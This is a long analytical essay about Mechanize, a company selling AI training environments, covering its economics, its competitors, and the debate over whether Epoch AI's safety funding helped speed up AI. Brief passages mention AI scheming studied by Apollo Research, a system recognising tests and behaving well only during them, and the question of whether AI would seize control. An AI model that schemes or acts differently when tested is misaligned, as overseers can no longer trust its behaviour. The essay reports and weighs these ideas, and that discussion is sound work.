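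The founders estimated the quantity from DeepSeek's figures. If a person needs five minutes for each of R1's 600,000 problems, the whole set would take about six years of non-stop work. That stage of R1's training used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using 6 × 10²⁶, close to what leading developers were using for the first stage of training, would require a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of work. The founders rounded this up to 10,000 years and compared it with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

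That is a very rough estimate, as they acknowledged. Their six years count every hour of the day, every day of the week. At 2,000 working hours a year, the same problems would take one person 25 years, and the scaled-up set 25,000. The estimate could be off by more in the other direction, because they assumed that a future model will use as much computation per task as R1 did. A model that needed ten times as much for every word would use up the same budget on a tenth of the tasks.

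To produce so many tasks, they proposed replication training, in which a model rebuilds software that already exists. The model receives a detailed specification of, say, a small program that encrypts files, and writes its own version. The grader then runs both programs on the same inputs and checks whether the outputs match. Grading is unusually objective because the original program supplies the correct answers. There is also a vast amount of software to copy, just as there was of text to train GPT-3.

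The founders thought this would teach models to follow long instructions exactly, notice their own errors and keep going until the work was finished. They conceded that programmers rarely have to make exact copies, and that writing tests thorough enough to catch every difference takes a lot of engineering. They doubted that replication alone would lead to full automation, because a model might become very good at building what a specification describes and still be poor at deciding what to build.

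### What a training task is worth

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should pay much more for each task. They estimated the compute cost of a task from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, charged for its Grok 4 model. An attempt at a leading training task used about 100,000 tokens at the time, so one attempt cost $1.50, a group of 64 cost $96, and using the task in five training runs cost $480.

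They expected attempts to become five times as long within a year, which would raise the lifetime cost of computation to $2,400 per task. They argued that it would then make little sense to save money by buying the task itself for $100, and compared this to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The essay is right that a lab wastes every run if it runs a faulty task 320 times. This does not establish how much a lab should pay for a task. A lab needs both computation and good tasks, but that doesn't mean it should spend equally on them. The right split depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $500 one, and the essay has no data on this. The essay may also overstate the cost of computing, because xAI's price includes any profit it makes, and a lab gives up that profit only if it could have sold the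 same capacity to customers. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so its founders had an interest in the conclusion.

Mechanize's costs suggest that the prediction was in the right range, or even too low. The company says a typical task takes one engineer about a week, which at a salary of $350,000 a year costs about $6,700 before bonuses, computing and rent. Unless Mechanize is losing money on each task, it must charge more than a few thousand dollars or sell the same task to several labs.

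This way of working also falls far short of the 10,000 years of tasks in the June essay. If 25 of Mechanize's staff each finished a task every week, they would produce about 1,250 a year. Even if each task represented a full week of human work, a year's output would amount to about 24 years of work, and reaching 10,000 would take more than four centuries. Mechanize already automates part of the process and expects to automate more, but for now it makes a small number of tasks carefully, in line with the August essay.

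### The company in 2026

Mechanize described itself in May 2026 as a software company that sells environments to "the leading AI labs". It did not train models and had no plans for a consumer product. It still focused on software engineering, and its long-term goal was still to automate all valuable work.

The company's website doesn't name any customers, and Anthropic is the only one the press has identified. In September 2025, AI News (2025) republished a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic on environments. This is reasonable evidence that the relationship existed then, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic bought or whether it was still a customer in late 2026. Douglas, one of the original investors, worked at Anthropic, which makes the connection more plausible but doesn't show that he arranged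 it.

The number of staff is harder to establish. One Mechanize job advertisement gives a team of about 20, the company's undated description of the work gives around 35, and Rocketlist's *Mechanize, Inc*, a profile on a jobs site, listed 40 in August 2026. The company probably grew from about 20 people to about 40, since job advertisements often stay online after their details are out of date.

In September 2025 Mechanize was offering software engineers $500,000 a year. By June 2026 it was advertising the same job at $300,000 to $400,000, plus shares and a bonus. One advertisement listed a base salary of $350,000, with bonuses that could exceed that amount for the best engineers and bring their total pay above $700,000. The company measures output by the number of tasks an engineer finishes, which makes such bonuses easy to calculate. It also offered $200,000 for a job ordering meals and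 running errands.

Mechanize advertised its highest salary, $500,000, for a research engineer in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The engineer would build tests to detect misaligned behaviour in models. A lab could use such tests to make its models safer, so not everything Mechanize planned to sell was aimed purely at making AI more capable. But this was one position, and the company otherwise mostly hired people to build coding tasks or to recruit those who would.

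Two services that track startups report that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in the spring of 2026. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* dates the announcement to 24 April, values the company at $500 million including the new money, and lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot. Signalbase instead names Friedman and Collison, who had backed Mechanize from the start. Perhaps all five took part, or Signalbase copied the names from Mechanize's website. The amount is fairly reliable because both services report it, but the valuation is less certain because only one does.

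If the valuation is right, the new investors received less than 2% of the company. Paying 35 employees an average of $300,000 would cost $10.5 million a year, more than the round raised. Mechanize probably depends on revenue from labs, and its high salaries suggest that the labs pay well.

### Competing suppliers

Mechanize has many competitors. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies that supply environments. Several build working imitations of popular software, such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, and combine them into larger tasks. A model might be halfway through writing a program when a simulated colleague messages it on Slack to ask for a change. An imitation of a single website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis.

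Some competitors have raised much more money. Deeptune, a New York company, announced a $43 million investment in March 2026. It simulates the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep software running, according to Fortune (2026), and its backers included Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The training-data company Mercor bought it less than four months later. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Deeptune had by then recreated hundreds of business applications, and that Mercor could draw on more than five million experts to write tasks and check results. Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies with their own code, support tickets and email, raised $40 million in the same period. Its investors include Jeff Dean and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M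 to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

| Company | What it supplies | Reported money |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | A small number of hand-made software engineering tasks | $9.1 million raised in spring 2026 |
| Deeptune | Imitations of business software for office tasks | $43 million raised in March 2026; Mercor bought it in July |
| Bespoke Labs | Simulated companies for long tasks | $40 million in total, announced in July 2026 |
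| Mercor | Experts who write and check tasks; Deeptune's environments | In early talks in July 2026 at a valuation of about $20 billion |

Older data companies such as Scale AI and Surge have also started building environments, and the labs build their own. According to The Decoder, the labs' efforts date back to the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, months before Mechanize existed.

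Mechanize's share of this is probably small. At $6,700 each, 1,250 tasks a year would be worth about $8.4 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic alone had reportedly discussed spending. Even if Mechanize charged three times its labour costs and sold everything to Anthropic, its sales would be only about 2.5% of that amount. If Mechanize closed, its customers could spend the money elsewhere, and its engineers could join a competitor or a lab.

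How much the labs would lose depends on the quality of the tasks. Barnett told TechCrunch that Mechanize wanted to supply a few robust environments, while larger data companies made many simple ones. If good coding tasks are as scarce as the founders claim, competitors could not immediately replace Mechanize's, and the labs might lose several months' worth of some kinds of training material. The claimed valuation of $500 million for a company of about 40 people suggests that some investors believe this. But nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without Mechanize's tasks, and a long delay is unlikely because its competitors are receiving large sums of money.

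## The charge that safety money helped speed up AI, and the replies

Mechanize's launch on 17 April 2025 angered many people who had admired Epoch's work. TechCrunch's report, *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), describes X users attacking the company's aim and complaining that it damaged Epoch, which people had trusted as an impartial check on AI developers' claims. A director at Epoch posted, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis." Epoch's own account had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which one EA Forum user took as a tacit endorsement.

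Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Tamay Besiroglu, "You are a traitor," according to Dyos. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, said he had "huge respect" for what the founders had done at Epoch. But he thought automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people and help bring about runaway AI.

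In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected more reactions from people who worry about AI risk. Adam Scholl called full automation one of the most harmful aims anyone could pursue. Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no answer to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as the economy and the state stop needing their work. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that work to speed up AI. He thought the AI safety community was very good at discovering what gives people power over AI, and that somebody then always rushed to use it.

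Seán Ó héigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, took the opposite view. He wanted companies to build AI for particular jobs instead of general superintelligence, and saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Ngo answered that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialised product, since Mechanize wanted agents that could handle long, vague tasks and coordinate with other people. In practice Mechanize has concentrated on software engineering, but that focus is worrying for anyone who fears runaway progress, because much of AI research consists of writing software.

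Others were mainly concerned about workers. Dyos wrote that economists had warned that startups of this kind could cause mass unemployment. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who found the pitch short on empathy and on policies for people who lose their jobs. The newsletter itself argued that automation would free many people from miserable work, but would be good only if those people ended up better off.

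### What Sevilla and the founders told their critics

In early 2025, before Mechanize existed, a LessWrong user asked whether Epoch was making a catastrophe more likely, since it built benchmarks, told investors how much AI mattered and hardly mentioned the risks. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied that he took the risks seriously and had helped to start Epoch partly to understand them. But he had grown more sceptical over the previous two years, because society had reacted to AI, he had taken part in several risk assessments, and AI had developed more gradually than he had expected ten years earlier. He worried more about a few companies controlling AI than about a violent takeover. He favoured slightly faster development, partly so that his parents and friends could benefit, but said he felt very nervous about this and called his beliefs "brittle".

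He added that Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss risk publicly because they disagreed with one another about it, did not want to alienate sceptics, and thought the evidence was too thin to write about. Some stakeholders hoped that Epoch would speak out once it had gained influence, but Sevilla told them not to expect that.

After the launch, Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch. He also wrote on X that he put the chance of AI being bad for humans overall at 15%, and that he would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. This upset some members of the effective altruism movement, which asks people to give everyone's interests equal weight. One EA Forum user defended Sevilla, saying that Epoch couldn't help his relatives without helping everyone else alive, so he was really putting present people before future ones.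 Another replied that this was still a bias if it led him to favour people old enough to need AI's benefits soon.

People also disagreed about whether the founders had betrayed anyone. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to acceleration: "we were allies in one context, but no longer." Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Epoch had clearly presented safety as a priority, and quoted Sevilla's answer from earlier that year as evidence.

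jeroen w, an EA Forum user, asked the founders for a detailed explanation of why their project was worth the risk, and suggested a public debate on the forum. Matthew Barnett did argue his case there. He still considered himself an effective altruist, and thought that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in a movement that was supposed to follow the evidence. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called Elmore's accusation unreasonable, though he was unsure about the merits of the company.

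The charge of capability drift combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Donations paid for skills, reputation and contacts that the founders used to speed up AI | Methods, investors or customers that Mechanize gained through Epoch |
| Epoch's benchmarks and research help AI developers | Decisions that developers made differently because of Epoch's work |
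| The founders' support for faster AI biased forecasts that others relied on | Errors that lean one way more than those of forecasters with other views |
| Donors should have foreseen this | Warnings that were available before each grant |

### What the founders gained at Epoch

Barnett denied the most serious version of the first claim. He wrote that Mechanize had its own investors, that nobody had diverted charitable money to it, and that it did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' previous jobs. Chris Leong, a critic who posts as casebash, thought the word "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of such use. Barnett replied that Leong was treating an accusation as credible when nobody had offered evidence for it.

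He had a point, since nobody has publicly shown that Mechanize took anything belonging to Epoch. Epoch says it may negotiate a fair price when former staff want to make money from work they did there, but neither organisation has announced such a deal.

The claim is true in the weaker sense that safety money helped the founders gain skills and reputation. Nanda, while defending Barnett, granted that they had gained both, and Nat Friedman had backed FrontierMath before he backed Mechanize. But the amount of money involved was modest, and the donors also received the research they had paid for. Epoch had about 20 staff, and four of them left for Mechanize. If their share of Epoch's costs matched their share of its staff, they accounted for about $2.6 million of the $13.2 million that Open Philanthropy granted up to April 2024. This estimate is probably too high, because they did not all work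 at Epoch from the start and the last grant was meant to cover two years.

People also disagreed about whether the founders owed their former donors anything more. Barnett thought it absurd that a past grant to his employer should bind him for life. One commenter replied that the critics' argument didn't require a lifelong obligation, since people often accept a temporary duty not to work for the other side after taking someone's money. The same commenter would probably not have blamed Barnett, who had spent years arguing against slowing AI down before he left.

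Leong complained mainly about the damage to trust, calling Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons". He argued that a forecasting organisation benefits from hiring people with varied opinions, because they catch one another's biases, and from outsiders who share information freely with its staff. If staff then use what they learned to profit from faster AI, outsiders will become more guarded and donors will want to know what every new employee believes. Leong suggested hiring more carefully and considering what people might do after they left.

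Another forum user thought this would ruin the forecasts, because if Epoch hired only people who expected dangerous AI soon, it would merely repeat the opinions it had selected for. Leong wanted a middle way, and posted and endorsed an answer from ChatGPT suggesting that Epoch could hire people with any view of the future as long as they accepted rules about conflicts of interest, possibly written into contracts, much as journalists of different politics all agree not to take bribes. The other user replied that contracts barring staff from founding AI companies would be onerous and probably illegal, and that people with unusual opinions would refuse to sign them.

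A third user noted that some people expect AI to take a long time and still consider it very dangerous, so Epoch could have had a wider range of views without hiring accelerationists. That is true, but avoiding accelerationists would still have excluded one side of the argument about whether faster AI is good. A narrower rule, such as a waiting period before senior staff sell to companies whose models they have tested, would exclude fewer people. It would also have dealt with the awkward month when two of Mechanize's founders were still working at Epoch.

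### What developers gain from Epoch's research

The best evidence that Epoch's work helps developers is Sevilla's LessWrong answer, in which he wrote that Epoch was willing to publish work that might "plausibly speed up AI development" for the sake of better public evidence. He gave FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training as examples. Epoch AI also says it has "gone to great lengths" to study what limits AI scaling. It names Google among the organisations it has advised or done research for, and companies presumably pay for such advice because they find it useful.

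It is much harder to say how useful Epoch's research has been to AI developers. No developer has publicly described making a decision differently because of it. An X user told Besiroglu that the founding of Mechanize was "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding into work on the most advanced models. The founding does not confirm this, because a researcher can change jobs without any developer having used the research.

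Ngo had a better argument. He said several researchers at AI labs had described good tests as a bottleneck, because a large team can use a test to decide what to work on. In December 2024, he had warned that publishing tests of AI's ability to do AI research was very similar to what someone would do to speed that research up. His argument applies more to FrontierMath than to Epoch's trend studies, because a lab that has trained large models knows its own costs and results better than Epoch does, while several hundred new research problems take months to write.

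Epoch's main reply is that a better-informed public is worth some acceleration. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in disaster, and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although Sevilla disagreed with both. This is good evidence that people outside the labs use the data, but weaker evidence that the data makes anyone safer, because Epoch's figures supported both a warning about the race to build superintelligence and Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should stay ahead of China in it.

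Epoch AI holds that people who know more about AI will on average make better decisions. A LessWrong reader of its mission statement objected that three of its own well-informed staff had just made "an incredibly bad decision". Three people can't refute a claim about averages, but Mechanize's founders and their critics had seen much the same data and still disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how much future people mattered. More data of the kind Epoch collects would not have settled those disagreements.

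Epoch's silence about risk also weakens its reply, as one critic had already argued during the FrontierMath dispute. A LessWrong commenter thought listeners to Epoch's podcast would conclude that well-informed people were not worried. Nanda doubted this, because such a specialised podcast mostly reaches people who already know the arguments. He is probably right about the podcast, but Epoch's charts also reach journalists and officials who may never have heard those arguments.

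The defence of Epoch's neutrality has a similar weakness. If Epoch campaigned for slower AI, sceptics and governments that wanted to encourage the industry would trust its figures less. It therefore makes no official policy recommendations, though its staff may give their own opinions. Sevilla said that Open Philanthropy left Epoch in full control of what it published, and that he had rejected topics Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. The trust that neutrality protects is a good reason for donors to fund Epoch if they believe that accurate information reduces risk, but it does not show that this belief was right.

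### The date of advanced AI and the speed of the transition

During the FrontierMath dispute, one defender argued that how abruptly advanced AI arrives matters more than when. Governments could notice problems and respond if AI took ten years to go from matching an ordinary researcher to surpassing every expert, but not if it took ten weeks. On this view, a benchmark that brings the whole process forward by a few days does little harm.

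The argument reduces the cost of acceleration but supplies no benefit, so better public information still has to outweigh whatever cost remains.

Mechanize might also affect the speed of AI development, because it is trying to automate software engineering. Leong called this choice even more irresponsible than the original plan. Barnett answered that he thought a software singularity was unlikely. A software singularity is a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

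A simple model shows what would have to be true. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the pace of research. Suppose also that whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | If the first doubling takes a year |
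|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | The second takes about 8 months, the third 6, and the whole infinite series ends within 3.5 years |
| 1 | The same | Efficiency doubles every year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | The second takes 2 years, the third 4 |

An r well above 1 would mean a very fast transition until something else limited it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which thezvi reviewed in detail, Besiroglu gave reasons to expect a slower transition. Returns to research diminish, which lowers r. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting, and doubling efficiency would not double the pace of research.

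But Besiroglu conceded that a software singularity would be quite likely if AI able to replace human workers arrived as early as 2027, because that would mean software had mattered more than enormous amounts of computing power. The founders' confidence that their work is safe therefore depends partly on their expectation that such AI is decades away, and that expectation has since come to look less secure. On the podcast, they said AI was not even very good at coding. A year later, Mechanize's own engineers rarely wrote code and mostly directed AI agents that wrote it.

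### Whether the founders' views biased Epoch's forecasts

People who want faster AI have a reason to believe it will arrive slowly and safely, since speeding it up then seems harmless. The founders' public forecasts are consistent with this motive. They told Patel that AI would not be able to do everything a remote worker can until 2040 to 2045. They reasoned that developers had increased computing power about ten billion times in ten years and could increase it perhaps another thousandfold before growth slowed. Thezvi objected that software was also improving quickly and that AI was already speeding up the work.

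But the opposite motive is at least as plausible. A startup that sells automation can attract investors more easily by predicting that automation is near. Ege Erdil's median forecast of 40 years for automating remote work, given in November 2023, would have made that harder, and he held that view well before he had a company to defend. Epoch also published forecasts with much earlier dates, including the interactive model that gave even odds of transformative AI by 2033. These forecasts make it less likely that the founders were trying to slant Epoch's output towards late dates.

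One forum user argued that optimists about AI safety have a financial reason not to change their minds, because someone who thinks AI is safe can get rich from it, while someone who thinks it is dangerous may feel unable to take the job. "The disparity in returns to optimism is epistemically toxic," the user wrote, even if everyone involved is honest. This concern applies to the founders from the time they began planning Mechanize. When they began is not public, but it would matter for judging what they published in their last months at Epoch.

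Epoch has sometimes underestimated AI progress, as when it suggested in July 2025 that some Tier 4 problems might stay unsolved for decades. But progress also surprised many forecasters who wanted to slow AI down, and Mechanize's founders had left Epoch by then. Showing bias would require comparing Epoch's forecasts with those that people of other views made on the same questions at the same time, to see whether Epoch underestimated progress more. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

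Epoch's data is easier to defend than its forecasts. Anyone can check a figure for the price of chips or the compute used to train a model. *AI 2027* used Epoch's figures to reach conclusions Sevilla rejected, which suggests that the figures favour neither side. After Mechanize was founded, Leong trusted Epoch's more subjective research somewhat less, but Epoch was still his "go-to-source in many cases".

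### What the donors could have known

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant in June 2022, little in Epoch's public work would have worried a donor who feared AI. But by the time it made the $4.1 million grant in April 2024, Barnett had argued against an indefinite pause in 2023, and Besiroglu and Erdil had written about the enormous growth that automation might bring. A donor who read these pieces would have known that some of Epoch's staff did not share its fears. Sevilla's clearest statements in favour of faster AI came later, in 2025.

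Donors could know that someone opposed a pause without knowing that they would start a company to automate the economy, but donors did have precedents. A LessWrong critic listed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence as companies founded in the name of safety that had, in the critic's opinion, made AI more dangerous. Ben Landau-Taylor joked about a neighbour who complained that AI startups kept eating his safety nonprofits, and who got a new one from Open Philanthropy each time.

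The precedents concern companies that began with safety as a stated goal, whereas Epoch was a research group whose staff went elsewhere. A donor who took the precedents seriously could still have asked what senior staff planned to do next, or whether Epoch had rules about selling to the labs. An EA Forum user thought the donors were partly to blame for not asking, but admitted that outsiders did not know whether they had asked.

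Another user asked whether Epoch should have returned unspent money. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so it may have spent some donations after its leaders changed their minds about risk. The user compared this with a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and keeps spending progressives' donations, but thought Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the information they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had shifted its focus mostly to AI, should refund its earlier donors too.

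The answer depends on what Open Philanthropy thought it was paying for. Sevilla thought it mainly wanted evidence for its own forecasts, and recalled that two senior people there had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because they could use it directly in their models. If he was right, the donor got what it wanted, and the views of Epoch's researchers mattered less. The claim that donors should have foreseen a company like Mechanize is therefore only partly convincing. They could have foreseen that some of Epoch's staff might go to work on making AI more capable, as people with those skills often do, and still have decided that the research was worth funding.

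### Apollo Research and work that others would have done

Epoch also trained people who went on to work on safety. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its co-founders, left to start Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Epoch says former staff founded Apollo and Mechanize out of "very different beliefs" about AI, and that incubating companies is not its purpose.

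Apollo is good evidence that Epoch did not select people who wanted faster AI. It is weaker evidence that donors' money helped on balance, because counting one safety group against one automation company doesn't show which had more effect. Nobody has compared what the two have changed. Ngo's warning about tests also applies to Apollo to some extent, since developers can use a test for dangerous abilities to learn how to produce those abilities.

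Another common reply is that the same things would have happened without Epoch or Mechanize. One EA Forum user thought it strange to treat Mechanize as a serious threat, since people start AI companies with wild ambitions all the time and most of them fail. This reply is now stronger because competing suppliers have grown, and Mechanize's customers could probably have bought similar tasks from them.

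The reply is less convincing for Epoch's research. Leong wanted donors to fund a competitor to Epoch. An Epoch employee responded by listing seven organisations whose work overlapped substantially with Epoch's, including METR, which tests AI models, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. But the employee also said there was far more to study than any one organisation could take on. Without Epoch, some of its work would presumably not have existed, including work that helped developers as well as everyone else.

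This reply also weakens the founders' own case for Mechanize. If other companies would have built the same environments at the same time, Mechanize has neither made AI more dangerous nor brought forward any of the benefits its founders promise.

### The founders' case for automation

The founders expect automation to make the world much richer. They told Patel that growth might reach 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth. They argue that AI workers would enlarge the labour force far faster than births could, and that plenty of demand remains, since world output is only about $10,000 per person while some people happily spend millions. Thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the first hour of the interview, in which the founders had stressed how little current AI could do. The two views are compatible if the large effects come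 late, as the founders expected.

Erdil said openly that wages would probably rise at first and eventually fall, after which people could live on the capital they owned. Besiroglu similarly told TechCrunch, as Dyos reported, that people receive rents, dividends and government welfare as well as wages. That income could support people who own shares or have a generous government. Workers with neither would need a new system of redistribution, and would have less power to demand one once employers no longer needed workers. Thezvi doubted that even people with capital could count on keeping it in an economy that AI controlled.

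Barnett's moral argument is mainly about people alive today. He expects faster AI to bring medical advances sooner, so that delay costs lives, and he does not think acceleration will predictably cause long-term harm large enough to outweigh this. The size of the risk matters a great deal here. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than

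30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

Sevilla's refusal to wait a century fits this calculation. A fall from 15% to 1% over 100 years is 0.14 percentage points a year, below the threshold even if every bad outcome killed everyone.

The threshold is much lower for anyone who also counts future generations. One LessWrong critic thought faster AI was hard to justify even if the risk were one in a million, unless unborn people counted for almost nothing. Nanda replied that many people care about the future without letting it outweigh every present concern.

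On these assumptions, if Mechanize brought advanced AI forward by one week, it would save about 580,000 lives, but it would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.007 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI anywhere near that precisely, so the disagreement depends on general judgments about how AI will behave and how much delay would help.

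Barnett also questioned the usual reason for treating human extinction as uniquely terrible. If an asteroid killed everyone, nothing would follow, but if AI replaced humanity, an AI civilisation might continue, and its members might be conscious and have lives worth living. He stressed that the death of everyone now alive would be a devastating tragedy, but argued that it would not necessarily destroy all future value, so preventing it should not automatically outweigh everything else. Another forum user objected that the change would be irreversible, so taking more time would be worthwhile even if AI's values turned out no worse than ours. The user argued that a slightly better chance of an excellent future could easily be worth more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. A second user thought some caution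 might have been right then too, given what people could have known beforehand.

### Whether anyone can change technology's course

The founders doubt that people can steer the distant future. On Patel's podcast, they argued that economic incentives overwhelm most deliberate efforts, that the values of AI systems would change over time whatever their makers intended, and that even Britain's campaign against slavery had mattered less in the long run than people think. Erdil thought people should concentrate on effects they could foresee, which are mostly effects on people who will be alive soon, rather than give up.

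A LessWrong critic accused the founders of trying to free themselves from moral obligations by claiming that everything was already determined. The accusation about motives is unfair, since historians have long argued about how much individuals matter. But the founders' argument does not support Mechanize very well, because if incentives decide both what people build and when, a startup can't save lives by hurrying. The founders could answer that a company can change when a technology arrives even if it can't prevent it. But then a regulator or a treaty might change the timing too, and a delay of several years could matter a great deal to safety researchers.

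### How strong the risk arguments are

The founders answered their critics most directly in November 2025, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument they could reply to, and treated its predictions as stories that no observation could disprove. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that they were accepting only empirical evidence. Many arguments about AI risk are logical because they concern systems that do not exist yet. Similarly, an engineer may have good reasons to expect a bridge to fail before anyone drives over it.

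Erdil had made a similar argument on the podcast. When Patel granted that there was some evidence that current models were well behaved, Erdil said there was "more than some evidence", and that he saw none that they would become misaligned once they were superintelligent. Thezvi was appalled, and told readers to look at how OpenAI's o3 was behaving. Good behaviour in one generation of models is some evidence about the next, but it is weak evidence about a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to behave well during it.

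Barnett gave a more detailed reason for optimism in a forum post. He argued that judging whether an action is ethical is usually easier than devising the action, so people should be able to supervise an AI slightly more capable than themselves and correct it in training. That AI could help them supervise the next one, and so on. Another user pointed to experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments. If Barnett's method worked, a chain of intermediate models should have made the supervision more reliable. The chain helped with chess puzzles, but not with predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to judging whether an AI is behaving well. The user thought the method might still work if every model in the chain were already aligned and reasoned carefully about what people wanted, but researchers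 would have to show this at each step.

The founders also doubted that powerful AI would want to seize control. They compared it to the United States, which could easily conquer Guatemala but has little to gain by doing so. They expected AI systems to be part of the economy and to get most of their resources through trade. Thezvi asked why AI systems would then leave the remaining resources to humans. One EA Forum user argued that trade is more attractive than conquest when the weaker side's work is worth having. If AI could do every job better and more cheaply, people would have no useful labour to sell, but they would still own land and other resources that AI systems could use. Achieving Mechanize's long-term goal of automating all valuable work would therefore remove one of the main reasons its founders give for expecting peace.

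## What Epoch and its funders did next, 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2025, seven weeks after the launch of Mechanize, Jaime Sevilla published *What is Epoch?*, the statement in which he called his organisation neutral on whether faster AI is good. In it, Epoch AI also made four promises about the benchmarks it would develop from then on:

- Epoch would own them.
- AI companies would get equitable access, for example because Epoch published the benchmark or sold access to any company for a fee.
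- Epoch would tell all contributors who was paying, without waiting for them to ask.
- Epoch would not release a benchmark without clearly naming its funders.

Sevilla conceded that OpenAI being the only AI company with access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. The promises on ownership and access address that problem, and the other two address complaints from contributors and readers who had learned of OpenAI's involvement too late.

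In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about both funding and data access before they took part, but Sevilla's June statement mentioned only funding. A mathematician might accept a company paying for a problem but object to the company receiving it. On its current funding page, Epoch AI again commits to disclosing both funding and data access.

None of the four promises would keep a benchmark from speeding up AI. If Epoch publishes a benchmark, every developer can use it to guide improvements to their models. That is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it doesn't address the concern that AI is advancing too fast.

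Sevilla denied that Epoch was a company incubator and did not rule out selling departing staff the rights to their work. Such a sale would compensate Epoch but would do little to satisfy a donor who objected to Mechanize's aims. He announced no waiting period before former staff could sell to AI developers, and no rule for staff who found a company while still employed at Epoch. Mechanize does not appear on Epoch's list of clients, which may omit engagements under $30,000.

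### The benchmarks that followed

OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, the set of 50 research-level problems, so the promises on ownership and access did not cover it. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) says that mathematicians wrote or improved most of the problems at a symposium, where a panel of experts tested and approved them. Epoch then gave OpenAI all but 20 of the problems, which it held out entirely. This holdout was stricter than in the lower tiers, but OpenAI still received 28 private problems, with solutions, that no competitor had.

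Epoch also disclosed this arrangement better. It announced the commission about six months before it released Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* mentions OpenAI's funding and access. The introductory page for all four tiers is vaguer, describing the project only as "supported by OpenAI", the same uninformative word Epoch used in December 2024.

The next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, was the first real test of the promises. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed polynomial is right, and each problem in the benchmark comes with a verifier, a program that does this kind of check.

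Epoch AI released a pilot version with 14 problems in early 2026 and named the funder, Schmidt Sciences, at the top of the announcement. It made the problems public and charged for access to the verifiers, which it promised to grant uniformly and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. The terms Epoch disclosed for the original FrontierMath problems gave the mathematicians who wrote them no comparable protection.

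By the full launch in July, OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses this and describes the benchmark as "owned solely by Epoch". The proceeds help cover its costs, mainly payments to mathematicians. OpenAI is again helping to pay for a FrontierMath benchmark and getting something its competitors lack, but this time they can buy it too. Epoch has not published the price, so it is hard to judge whether a small developer could afford it.

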